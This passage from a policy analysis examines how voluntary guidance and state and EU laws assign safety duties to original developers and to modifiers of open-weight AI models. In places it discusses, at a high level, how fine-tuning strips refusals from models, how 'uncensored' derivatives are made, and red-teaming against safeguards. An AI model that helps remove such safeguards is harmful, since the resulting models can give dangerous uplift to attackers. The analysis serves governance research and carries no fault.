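In July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues described modification as one of the newer and faster-changing parts of the value chain. They wrote that it "may warrant closer policy attention" as it matures, because changes to a model could introduce new risks. The number of derivatives now on Hugging Face suggests that it has matured, at least in volume. The November 2024 revision left modifiers' roles unchanged. The only changed assignments concern hosting services, and one looks like an editing mistake, since the revised guidance lists hosting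 services as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting.

### What a hosting service can do

Hosting services matter more in this scheme than in most discussions of original developers and modifiers. Srikumar and colleagues propose that these services set up a regular process for receiving complaints about models, reviewing them and taking action. A reviewer could check whether a model's documentation is complete, its developer tested it properly and the advice to users is adequate. For some models, the service could do this review before allowing the upload.

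The report raises three objections to reviewing models before upload. Developers often publish revisions, and reviewing each one would be burdensome. Review may also be hard to apply to models that are developed openly, from the first idea through to training. And it might turn the service from a neutral platform into a publisher. The report does not say what would follow from becoming a publisher, but a service would presumably worry about being held responsible for the models it approved.

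A service that runs the model on its own computers can monitor use directly and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. If people download the model instead, the service can take down the public copy or make it harder to find, but it cannot monitor what happens on their machines. Its sanctions also depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

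A service must also decide which models break its rules, and the report leaves that choice to the service. Hugging Face hosts popular "uncensored" derivatives, so it apparently does not take a model down merely because a modifier has removed its refusals.

### The trouble with licences

A responsible-use licence lets people use a model on condition that they avoid certain harmful applications. The original developer can define those applications, state the consequences of breaking the terms, and require people to accept the terms before they download the model.

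In general, only the owner of the rights, or someone acting for the owner, can enforce a licence, and Srikumar and colleagues think new ways to fund enforcement may be needed. Terms in different licences can conflict, or people may interpret them differently. Restrictions on use also go against the open-source tradition, which the deepfake project's leaders invoked as "Freedom 0". Users who dislike the restrictions may switch to a model with fewer of them. If the restricted models are also the safest, the licence could reduce both their use and the investment in them.

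A licence is probably more useful alongside a hosting service, because it gives the original developer grounds to ask the service to remove a derivative that breaks the terms, without first going to court. To make this workable, Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosting services list the licences whose terms are clear enough to act on. This would help with public copies and accidental breaches, but it would do very little to stop someone who has already downloaded the model and means to commit a crime with it.

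### How much weight the table can bear

Srikumar and colleagues call their summary table an "initial workshop consensus" but do not explain how the participants reached it or where they disagreed. They also list "which actors are best suited to carry out particular measures" as a remaining question, although the table appears to answer it.

It is also unclear how well modifiers were represented. The report acknowledges 28 people by name, including several from GitHub and others from Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. None is from the four organisations it gives as examples of model adapters. Others among the 50 experts at the workshop may have represented modifiers, but the named contributors lean towards researchers, policy groups and larger companies.

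The table's biggest omission is a threshold for when a change to a model is large enough to require a new safety evaluation. The table treats a hobbyist who compresses a model to fit on a laptop the same as a company that spends months retraining one.

The Partnership had already written something close to such a rule. Its guidance website encourages original developers to repeat the safety process after a major update. Signs of a major update include a drastic gain in capability, new risks that need evaluation, and meaningfully wider harmful or beneficial uses. Adding video to a text model or connecting a model to live databases would count. Modifiers make changes like these too, and the same test could apply to them. It would need some adjusting, because a modifier may not know that its model poses new risks until somebody has tested it, though new kinds of input and new connections are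 easy to notice.

The website also classifies publishing a fine-tuned model as one kind of "research release" but excludes small individual projects from that category, which offers a starting point for exempting the smallest modifiers. The later table has no such exemption.

The revised guidance has another gap: it has no checklist of what modifiers should do when a frontier model is released openly, though derivatives of such models could be the most dangerous of all. Of its three checklists, the one for open models covers "advanced" models, the tier below the frontier. The other two cover frontier models that are released with restrictions or used inside a company. For frontier models, the Partnership advises developers to begin with a staged or restricted release and consider opening the model later.

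The Partnership's guidance is voluntary, so it also depends on companies choosing to follow it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, for four evaluation practices suited to open models. One family met all four, and most met none. The researchers chose these standards themselves, so the result does not measure compliance with the Partnership's guidance, but it suggests that original developers often neglect the kind of testing that the table most clearly assigns to them. Modifiers have less money and a weaker duty, so they are unlikely to do better.

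### Use and later work

GitHub endorsed the report on the day it came out. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), it argued that policymakers often understand companies that control a whole AI product better than open projects with many contributors, and that the report's map of actors would help. GitHub had co-hosted the workshop, so its endorsement was not independent. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the deployment guidance, and later authors have borrowed the map. None of this commits a company to carrying out the fifteen measures.

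In November 2024 the Partnership also urged the people drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to cover modifiers, hosting services and application developers as well as original developers. It offered its own guidance as a template.

The Partnership's later work has mostly been on other topics. As of August 2026, its page on *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* listed nothing newer than that advice to the EU. Judging by their titles, its reports from September 2025 to May 2026 are mostly about AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, and outside checks on AI companies.

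The closest follow-up, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), collects more than 70 examples of how organisations record the effects of their models after release, and it recommends sharing information about the applications that others build on them. The Partnership followed it in April 2026 with a progress report on 13 original developers. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the progress report is based on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what those developers had made public.

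The Partnership found in 2026 that companies that run their own services can learn, without compromising privacy, how and why people use their models. This finding matters for derivatives because a company cannot learn the same things when people download its model and run it themselves. The Partnership also found that original developers report child sexual abuse material, but that nobody knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

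## Guidance from the American and British safety institutes

The Partnership's table leaves open who should test a derivative for dangers outside its intended use. The US government has described how to run such tests in far more detail, though mostly from the original developer's side. Its main text is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also numbered NIST AI 800-1. The institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, published this first draft in July 2024. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025 and is roughly three times as long, mainly because of new appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Both drafts are voluntary guidance.

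The American institute took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order. Such a model must be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and either perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it does. The guidance can therefore cover a model that is harmless as released, if others could easily modify it to perform such tasks. The definition applies whether or not the developer has added safeguards.

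The minimum size excludes many models. For example, the Llama model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned had 7 billion parameters, so the guidance would not cover it or its derivatives. The guidance also covers only deliberate misuse. Accidents are covered in other documents.

### From forecast to response

The second draft has seven objectives, and the first four concern work that starts long before release. A developer first forecasts what its planned model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models already in use, which the institute calls proxy models. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. The developer estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

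The estimate should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. The cyber appendix gives an example. Suppose that a model automates a task that takes up 20% of a hacker's working time. The hacker now needs only 80% as long for each attack, so the number of attacks in a given period rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25.

If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is a quarter of the harm such attacks already cause. The institute doubts real cases are this simple. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, which would lower the figure, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which would raise it.

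Next, the developer plans which safeguards each dangerous capability would need and allows enough time and money for them. If the plan depends on keeping the weights secret, the developer should wait to build the model until it can protect the weights from theft.

The institute suggests that the developer then evaluate the model, starting with cheap automated tests. If the model fails even an easy version of a dangerous task, the developer may be able to stop there, but a worrying or unclear result calls for a more expensive test. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, are at the expensive end. The developer should also hire a red team, a group that tries to get past the safeguards, and give it resources comparable to a real attacker's.

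The release decision depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If that risk is too high, the developer considers changing or delaying the release. After release, the developer watches for misuse, responds to incidents and publishes reports on how it manages risk.

Once an open-weight model is public, attackers already have it, so a modifier who follows the institute's guidance on marginal risk would compare the derivative with that model and count only the difference. This seems fair to a modifier who made a small change, but a series of modifiers could each add a little danger and correctly report that their own contribution was small. The institute does not discuss this cumulative risk.

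### What the original developer should assume about later changes

Both drafts advise the original developer to test more than the model it plans to ship. In the first, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to assess what an attacker could do with the model's weights and the ability to connect it to other tools. The second advises them to get the best possible performance out of the model during testing, for example by fine-tuning it. OpenAI later did something similar with one of its own open models. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should account for the difference when interpreting the results.

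Similar reasoning applies to red-teaming. The developer considers every level of access an attacker might have, from a paid interface to the weights, and finds the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. If the red team succeeds only with the weights, that might reassure a company that sells access through an interface, but it should worry one that is about to publish the weights.

The institute also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning how to misuse or improve a model after its release. Both drafts cite Davidson and colleagues, who recommend a similar margin after reviewing cheap ways to improve models, but neither draft specifies its size. In the cyber appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes that time-limited testing cannot reproduce everything attackers and security researchers will try once they have the model. It suggests forecasting the later gains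 and says that better forecasting methods are still needed.

Since a developer cannot recall published weights, the second draft suggests first offering a model through an interface to see how people use it, and only then considering whether to release the weights. It also mentions training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The biology appendix notes that someone who steals the weights of a filtered model can fine-tune it on the missing material. Someone who downloads the weights legally can do the same.

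In the second draft, the institute advises the original developer to keep a channel open for reports of misuse after the weights are out, and to work with hosting services on versions that someone has distributed in order to increase misuse. The latter advice could cover the popular "uncensored" derivatives on Hugging Face, at least where that purpose is clear. The guidance gives the original developer little else to do about derivatives that already exist.

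The glossary in both drafts defines a model's "distribution channels" to include fine-tuned versions that another company offers. The original developer should monitor these channels and ask those who run them to watch for misuse and share what they find. Read literally, this means that a company whose model has thousands of derivatives should contact everyone who serves one. The institute probably had a few large commercial partners in mind. Neither draft requires modifiers to respond to these requests.

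In the guidance, threat profiles limit the changes that an original developer has to consider. The developer needs to consider only fine-tunes that would help a particular kind of attacker with a particular task, which is more manageable than predicting the risks of every possible change. This works less well for dangers that nobody thought to profile. The guidance also does not list the changes a developer must anticipate or give a rule for deciding which ones it could not reasonably have foreseen.

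### How the second draft treats everyone else

The first draft says very little about parties other than the original developers. It lists "downstream developers and deployers" alongside auditors, campaign groups and government agencies, says that they "are not the focus of this document", and encourages them to share information and cooperate. It says original developers should tell those who build on a model how to manage its risks, but not what the recipients should then do.

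The second draft has a two-page section on eight groups. Much of the draft's map of the supply chain, including the term "model adapters" for modifiers, comes from the Partnership on AI's report.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance covers modifiers in the same entry as application builders and deployers. The institute warns all three groups that their systems may inherit risks from the original model and that their own design choices can change those risks. According to the guidance, they "can use information shared from the initial developer as a starting point" and should then review all seven objectives "if necessary", paying particular attention to the two on safeguards and monitoring.

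The institute recommends the measurement objective to outside auditors and academic researchers, but it is not one of the two recommended to modifiers. A modifier who reviewed all seven objectives would still find the testing advice, but one who read only the recommended two might add a filter and monitor the model's users without ever checking whether fine-tuning had made the model more dangerous. The entry is also about "deployment-specific" risks, which leaves much the same gap as the Partnership's table.

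Hosting services such as Hugging Face "can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse risks", and they can monitor for misuse and report evidence of it to help make those terms effective. The advice for app stores is similar, and stores that let people use a model directly can add their own safeguards. Nearly all of these measures are phrased as things the companies can do rather than things they should do.

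### Resources, access and knowledge

The second draft gives three reasons for treating original developers differently: they have "the most insight" into a model's design and basic capabilities, can reduce risks early in its development, and control how others first get access to it. The draft has no formula for adjusting duties to an actor's circumstances. It addresses resources in only one general sentence, which allows that practices "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer". The institute doesn't say which practices a small developer may skip.

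A method in the biology appendix is more useful to a small modifier. Suppose laboratory studies have found that model A gives real help with making viruses. If model B does much worse than A on a cheap question-and-answer test about laboratory problems, B's developer might conclude, without running a laboratory study, that B's risk is manageable. The institute calls this approach especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

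A modifier could compare its derivative with the original model in the same way. It would need the original's results from the expensive studies, which it could get only if the original developer had published them or would share them. The institute recommends publishing such results where security allows. Even with those results, the comparison is less reassuring if the derivative does about as well as the original or better, and a cheap test may miss what fine-tuning has changed. The cost of more thorough testing is a serious problem for small firms.

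### What the commenters asked for, and what they got

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's announcement of the second, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They did not all agree on how the draft should change.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry with nearly 400 members, objected that the draft presumed all dual-use models were alike. It also wanted the institute to admit that no one can yet measure misuse risk well, and to label a practice "aspirational" wherever it had no technical guidance to offer. The complaint that the draft asked original developers for more than the science allowed would apply more strongly to modifiers, who usually have less expertise.

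Safety researchers were more inclined to ask for additions to the guidance. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, praised the draft but noted that developers would also need guidance on accidents and on models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* that the objectives should cover a model's whole life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. Guidance arranged this way would be easier to extend to those who modify a model partway through its life, though IAPS asked only for fuller coverage and did not propose transferring duties.

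Open-source developers were most at risk from guidance that assumed a company could always monitor its users and withdraw its model. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

NIST's list of main changes includes a stronger emphasis on marginal risk, adjustments to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for developers of open models, and new material for others in the supply chain. The two drafts also differ in ways NIST does not list.

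| Question | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is too much? | The developer sets a threshold for each threat profile | The developer matches safeguards to capabilities and considers its own tolerance for risk |
| What if the risk is still too high at release? | Change, delay or cancel the release | Change or delay the release |
| What if no available safeguard is good enough? | Change the development plan or do not develop the model | Change the development plan, with delay if necessary |
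| How can a developer monitor a model whose weights are public? | Look for other ways to detect patterns of misuse | Keep a channel for reports and work with hosting services |
| What should modifiers do? | Share information and cooperate | Start from the original developer's information, then consider safeguards and monitoring |

The second draft is somewhat less demanding of original developers. It no longer mentions cancelling a release, though the heading over its advice on inadequate safeguards still tells developers to stop developing a model that presents significant misuse risk. The changes partly satisfy anyone who thought the first draft was too demanding, but they loosen the wording rather than transfer work to modifiers. NIST says model developers are still "the main audience".

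The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded guidance for the rest of the supply chain. Only one paragraph of the added guidance covers those who modify models.

### A draft without a final version

The second draft came out on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had called for it. The draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which he could not revoke because it is a statute, so the draft kept part of its legal basis. According to FR Tracker, a site that follows official notices, the comment period still ran until 15 March.

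In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presenting the change as a move away from regulation. The centre was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess AI systems from rival countries. Its work still overlaps heavily with the subjects covered in the draft. According to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026.

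The draft appears to be dormant. NIST last updated its announcement in February 2025, and there is no sign that it has finalised or withdrawn the guidance. It has meanwhile published other documents in the same series, including NIST AI 800-4, on practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after deployment. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a news article that was later updated, calls the guidance "active and current" as of August 2025. This is weak evidence against dormancy, because the article comes from an outside site and describes the position only five months after comments closed. Developers can still follow the second draft voluntarily.

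### The British institute's work on safeguards

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has no regulatory powers, and its work on this subject is more technical than the American draft. *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) gives developers five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan to reassess them after release, and judge whether all of this is enough. The last two steps suit a company that can still change its safeguards after release, but they are much harder to carry out for weights that people have already downloaded.

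The institute has also worked on safeguards meant to survive modification. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its researchers and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biological threats from the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. This gives some support to the American draft's recommendation to filter training data, though the models were small by current standards. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool, so a modifier could restore some of the danger without fine-tuning.

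These publications discuss modifiers mainly as people whose changes a safeguard must withstand. They give original developers better ways to prepare for modification but don't set out what honest modifiers should test or whom they should tell.

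## California's attempt to make developers answer for derivatives

The American institute's guidance was voluntary, but in 2024 California came close to giving it some legal weight. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to consider the guidance while meeting binding safety duties. Several of these duties extended to derivatives, including those made by people with no connection to the original developer. The California Legislature passed the final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

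### Where a modifier became a developer

The bill applied to "covered models", which included any original model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a separate covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning became a developer, with the same duties as the company that trained the original.

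A model fine-tuned below that threshold was a "covered model derivative". Its modifier had none of a developer's duties, and the original developer had to take the derivative into account. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, such as adding tools or removing safeguards. Changes other than fine-tuning never made the modifier a developer, however dangerous the result.

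The bill's fine-tuning threshold was high, at 30% of the computation used to train the smallest covered model. The fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically took less than 1% of the original training computation, so a modifier could have improved a model substantially and stayed far below the threshold. The bill also did not say whether a series of fine-tunes by different people would count together.

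The definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting error. It covers a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every fine-tune that costs $10 million or less. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $10 million buys 10^25, so only fine-tunes using between 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations would have been derivatives. Fine-tuning a covered model on Alpaca for a few dollars would have produced a model that was neither covered nor a derivative.

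Hardly anyone can have intended this. The commentator Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* treats the computation threshold as the point where a fine-tune stops being a derivative, which implies that smaller fine-tunes are derivatives. The bill also instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court would probably have counted small fine-tunes as derivatives, and the rest of this account assumes so, but a defendant would certainly have argued otherwise.

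### What the original developer owed

Before it started training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model, or derivatives of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and harms of similar gravity. The developer also had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of later modification and addressed the possibility of someone using the model to modify models or build another covered model.

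Under the bill, a developer had to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place for the model and its derivatives. If either posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release the model. It had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor.

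Some of these duties stopped where the developer's control stopped, and others did not.

| Duty | Derivatives the developer controls | Derivatives others make from released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against unsafe modification through cybersecurity | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Test for risks that later modification could create | Yes | Yes |
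| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | Yes |
| Take reasonable care that harm can be traced to the model | Yes | Yes |

Press coverage tended to blur the difference between the bill's shutdown requirement and its duty of care. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability for models that developers "directly control", which is accurate for the shutdown requirement but too narrow for the duty of care.

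The split makes sense, because it put the duty where the original developer still had a choice, before release.

A developer could not use a licence to pass its liability to modifiers, because any contract term that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to the model was void. This would have blocked the arrangement that Cobbe and colleagues worry about, in which a powerful supplier keeps control of a supply chain but leaves its customers with the legal risk.

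The bill left enforcement of these duties to the attorney general. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any original model large enough to be covered, those maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million. According to Zvi, the state could fine a developer only if its carelessness caused or materially enabled critical harm, and could otherwise seek only a court order. The enrolled text was broader, allowing penalties for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and listing money damages as a separate remedy.

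### How the rule changed on the way

The earliest version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* required a developer to make a determination before training any covered model that was not itself a derivative. The developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, hazardous capabilities included those that would appear only after fine-tuning or other later changes. By April 2024 the Legislature had renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

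To qualify for the exemption, a developer still had to rule out dangers that might first appear after someone else fine-tuned its model. This was close to requiring a guarantee, and it is hard to see how a developer planning to publish its weights could have given one. The enrolled bill dropped the exemption and required developers to take reasonable care.

The fine-tuning threshold also changed. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes a threshold of 3×10^25 operations with no minimum cost; the $10 million minimum came afterwards. The bill does not explain the minimum, but it was probably meant to reassure start-ups and open-source projects that they would not become regulated as computing prices fell. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3×10^25 cost $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference at that price. Once prices fell by more than two-thirds, it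 would have exempted some modifiers who met the computation threshold.

The $10 million floor left another gap. A fine-tune that cost less than that would not have counted as a covered model, and if it used more than 3×10^25 operations, it would not have counted as a derivative either. A state agency could have updated the computation thresholds from 2027, which might have closed the gap, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

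### Would the duty have ended open release?

Opponents argued that nobody can guarantee what other people will do with released weights, and that companies would stop releasing them if the original developer had to answer for the results. The worry is serious because removing safeguards takes few resources, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any developer could predict or mitigate the risks of every possible change.

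Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the enrolled text supports this. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, under which a careful person is not liable merely because something went wrong. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A developer that released weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

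In practice, whether a developer could release a model's weights under the bill would have depended on what the model could do without its safeguards. If the developer fine-tuned the model to comply with every request and it was still no real help to someone building a weapon, the developer could release the weights and point to its tests. If the stripped model was a great help, the developer would have struggled to argue that a refusal an amateur could remove amounted to reasonable care, since someone was bound to remove it. The bill probably would have ended open release for models like that. Supporters could say that this was the purpose, while opponents could say that the state had no reliable way to tell the two kinds of model apart. Research on testing gave the opponents some support, since Davidson and colleagues treat a test before release as only a lower bound on what a model may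 later do.

The standard was also vague, which mattered more to open developers. The bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None mentioned whether the weights were public. If most comparable developers sold access through an interface, which gives them more control, an open developer might have looked careless by comparison even after doing everything it could. A court might have allowed for the difference, but nobody could have been sure of this before the first case.

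One fix would have been to say when a modifier's conduct relieves the original developer. New York tried this the following year.

### The veto

Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message* does not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open weights. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law ignoring them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

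Newsom's first objection bears on derivatives, though he did not draw the connection. Many small, specialised models are fine-tuned versions of other models. The bill addressed these only through its derivative rule, and only if they descended from a covered model. It did not apply to derivatives of smaller models, which make up most of the derivatives people download, so his complaint was fair for those.

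Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a hostile line-by-line reply, Zvi observed that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the bill's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, but it accurately describes the law that California passed next.

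### What SB 53 kept

California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lacks the vetoed bill's duty of reasonable care, ban on unreasonably risky releases and category of derivatives. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and must follow it. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Smaller developers above the computation threshold have lighter duties, mainly a basic report on each model.

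The threshold is still 10^26 operations, with no minimum cost. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as cumulative compute. The rule most clearly affects companies that build on their own earlier models, because they cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

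It is less clear what happens when one company builds on another's model. Suppose company A trains an open-weight model with 2×10^26 operations, and company B spends 4×10^25 operations and $40 million on fine-tuning it. Under SB 1047, B would have become a developer. Under SB 53, the new model appears to be a "frontier model", because its training took 2.4×10^26 operations in total. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. B is probably not one, because it used less than half the threshold amount.

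The better reading of the law is that a modifier becomes a regulated developer only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, more than three times SB 1047's threshold. A regulator could argue that B inherits A's total, because the definition of a developer refers back to the rule for adding up computation. But then a hobbyist who fine-tuned A's model for an afternoon would also be a frontier developer. The legislature can hardly have meant this, since it wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On the better reading, nobody in the example has to publish a report on B's model, because A did not release it and B is not covered.

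SB 53 has no express duty to anticipate modification either, but its definitions may still imply a limited one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's deployment of a frontier model will contribute to mass injury or enormous damage. Deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore arguably consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses catastrophic risk, although the law doesn't require it to test for them.

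In the law's 2025 findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may become dangerous enough to need further legislation, which partly answers Newsom's complaint about size. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### New York gave up more than California did

New York's first attempt was closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to test whether someone could modify a frontier model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. It also banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

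It also covered distillation, which SB 1047's definition of fine-tuning did not clearly reach. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's answers also counted as a frontier model if the training cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the distillation rule mostly prevented large companies from treating their distilled models as unregulated.

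The first RAISE Act also addressed the dispute over open release. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety measures. An open developer could still have been liable when someone did something as predictable as removing a model's refusals, but it would have had a defence if the harm came from a bizarre or highly skilled modification that it could not have expected.

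New York soon repealed its distillation rule, its test for modification and its ban on unreasonable risk. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amending law in March 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and largely copies California's definitions. Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold as it does in California, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

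Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's reading, says that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. That list does not include fine-tuning, so company B's position depends on the same definitions as in California.

### Illinois and the remaining duty

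Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes as modelled on the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, but omits the phrase about what that person has used or intends to use. This makes it slightly easier to argue that a modifier inherits the original developer's total, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions materially identical in all three states.

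| Law | Does fine-tuning count towards the threshold? | Can a modifier become a regulated developer? | Must the original developer anticipate modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It has its own threshold: 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | Yes, above that threshold | Yes, through testing, safeguards and the release decision |
| RAISE Act, first version | Not mentioned; distillation costing over $5 million has its own rule | Only after spending over $100 million on training frontier models | Yes, through testing |
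| SB 53 | Yes, added to the original training | Probably only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations | No express duty |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, as in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No express duty |
| SB 315 | Yes, as in SB 53 | Probably as in SB 53, with slightly looser wording | No express duty |

All three current laws require a report when a frontier developer releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. This requirement applies to the developer's own releases, not to versions modified and released by others. Large developers also explain in their frameworks how they decide which modifications count as substantial.

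The strongest remaining duty is one a large developer imposes on itself. If it promises in its framework to fine-tune each open-weight model for dangerous behaviour before release, it must do so, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first failure. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit of whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework contains only a vague sentence about modification, the auditor will have very little to check on that point.

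## The EU rule that a modifier takes over at one third of the original compute

Like the American legislators, the European Union had to decide how much a modifier must change a model before taking on a developer's duties. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives those duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition covers providers based anywhere, including those that give their models away, as long as they supply them in the course of a commercial activity.

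A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result under its own name seems to fit this definition. The Act's recitals cover this case, but recitals create no duties and only explain an EU law and help courts interpret it. According to recital 97, people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Under recital 109, someone who does so should have a provider's duties only for the modification, and could meet them by adding information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital specifies when a modified model becomes a new one. A literal reading might have made every business that published a fine-tuned model a provider.

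### The Commission's answer

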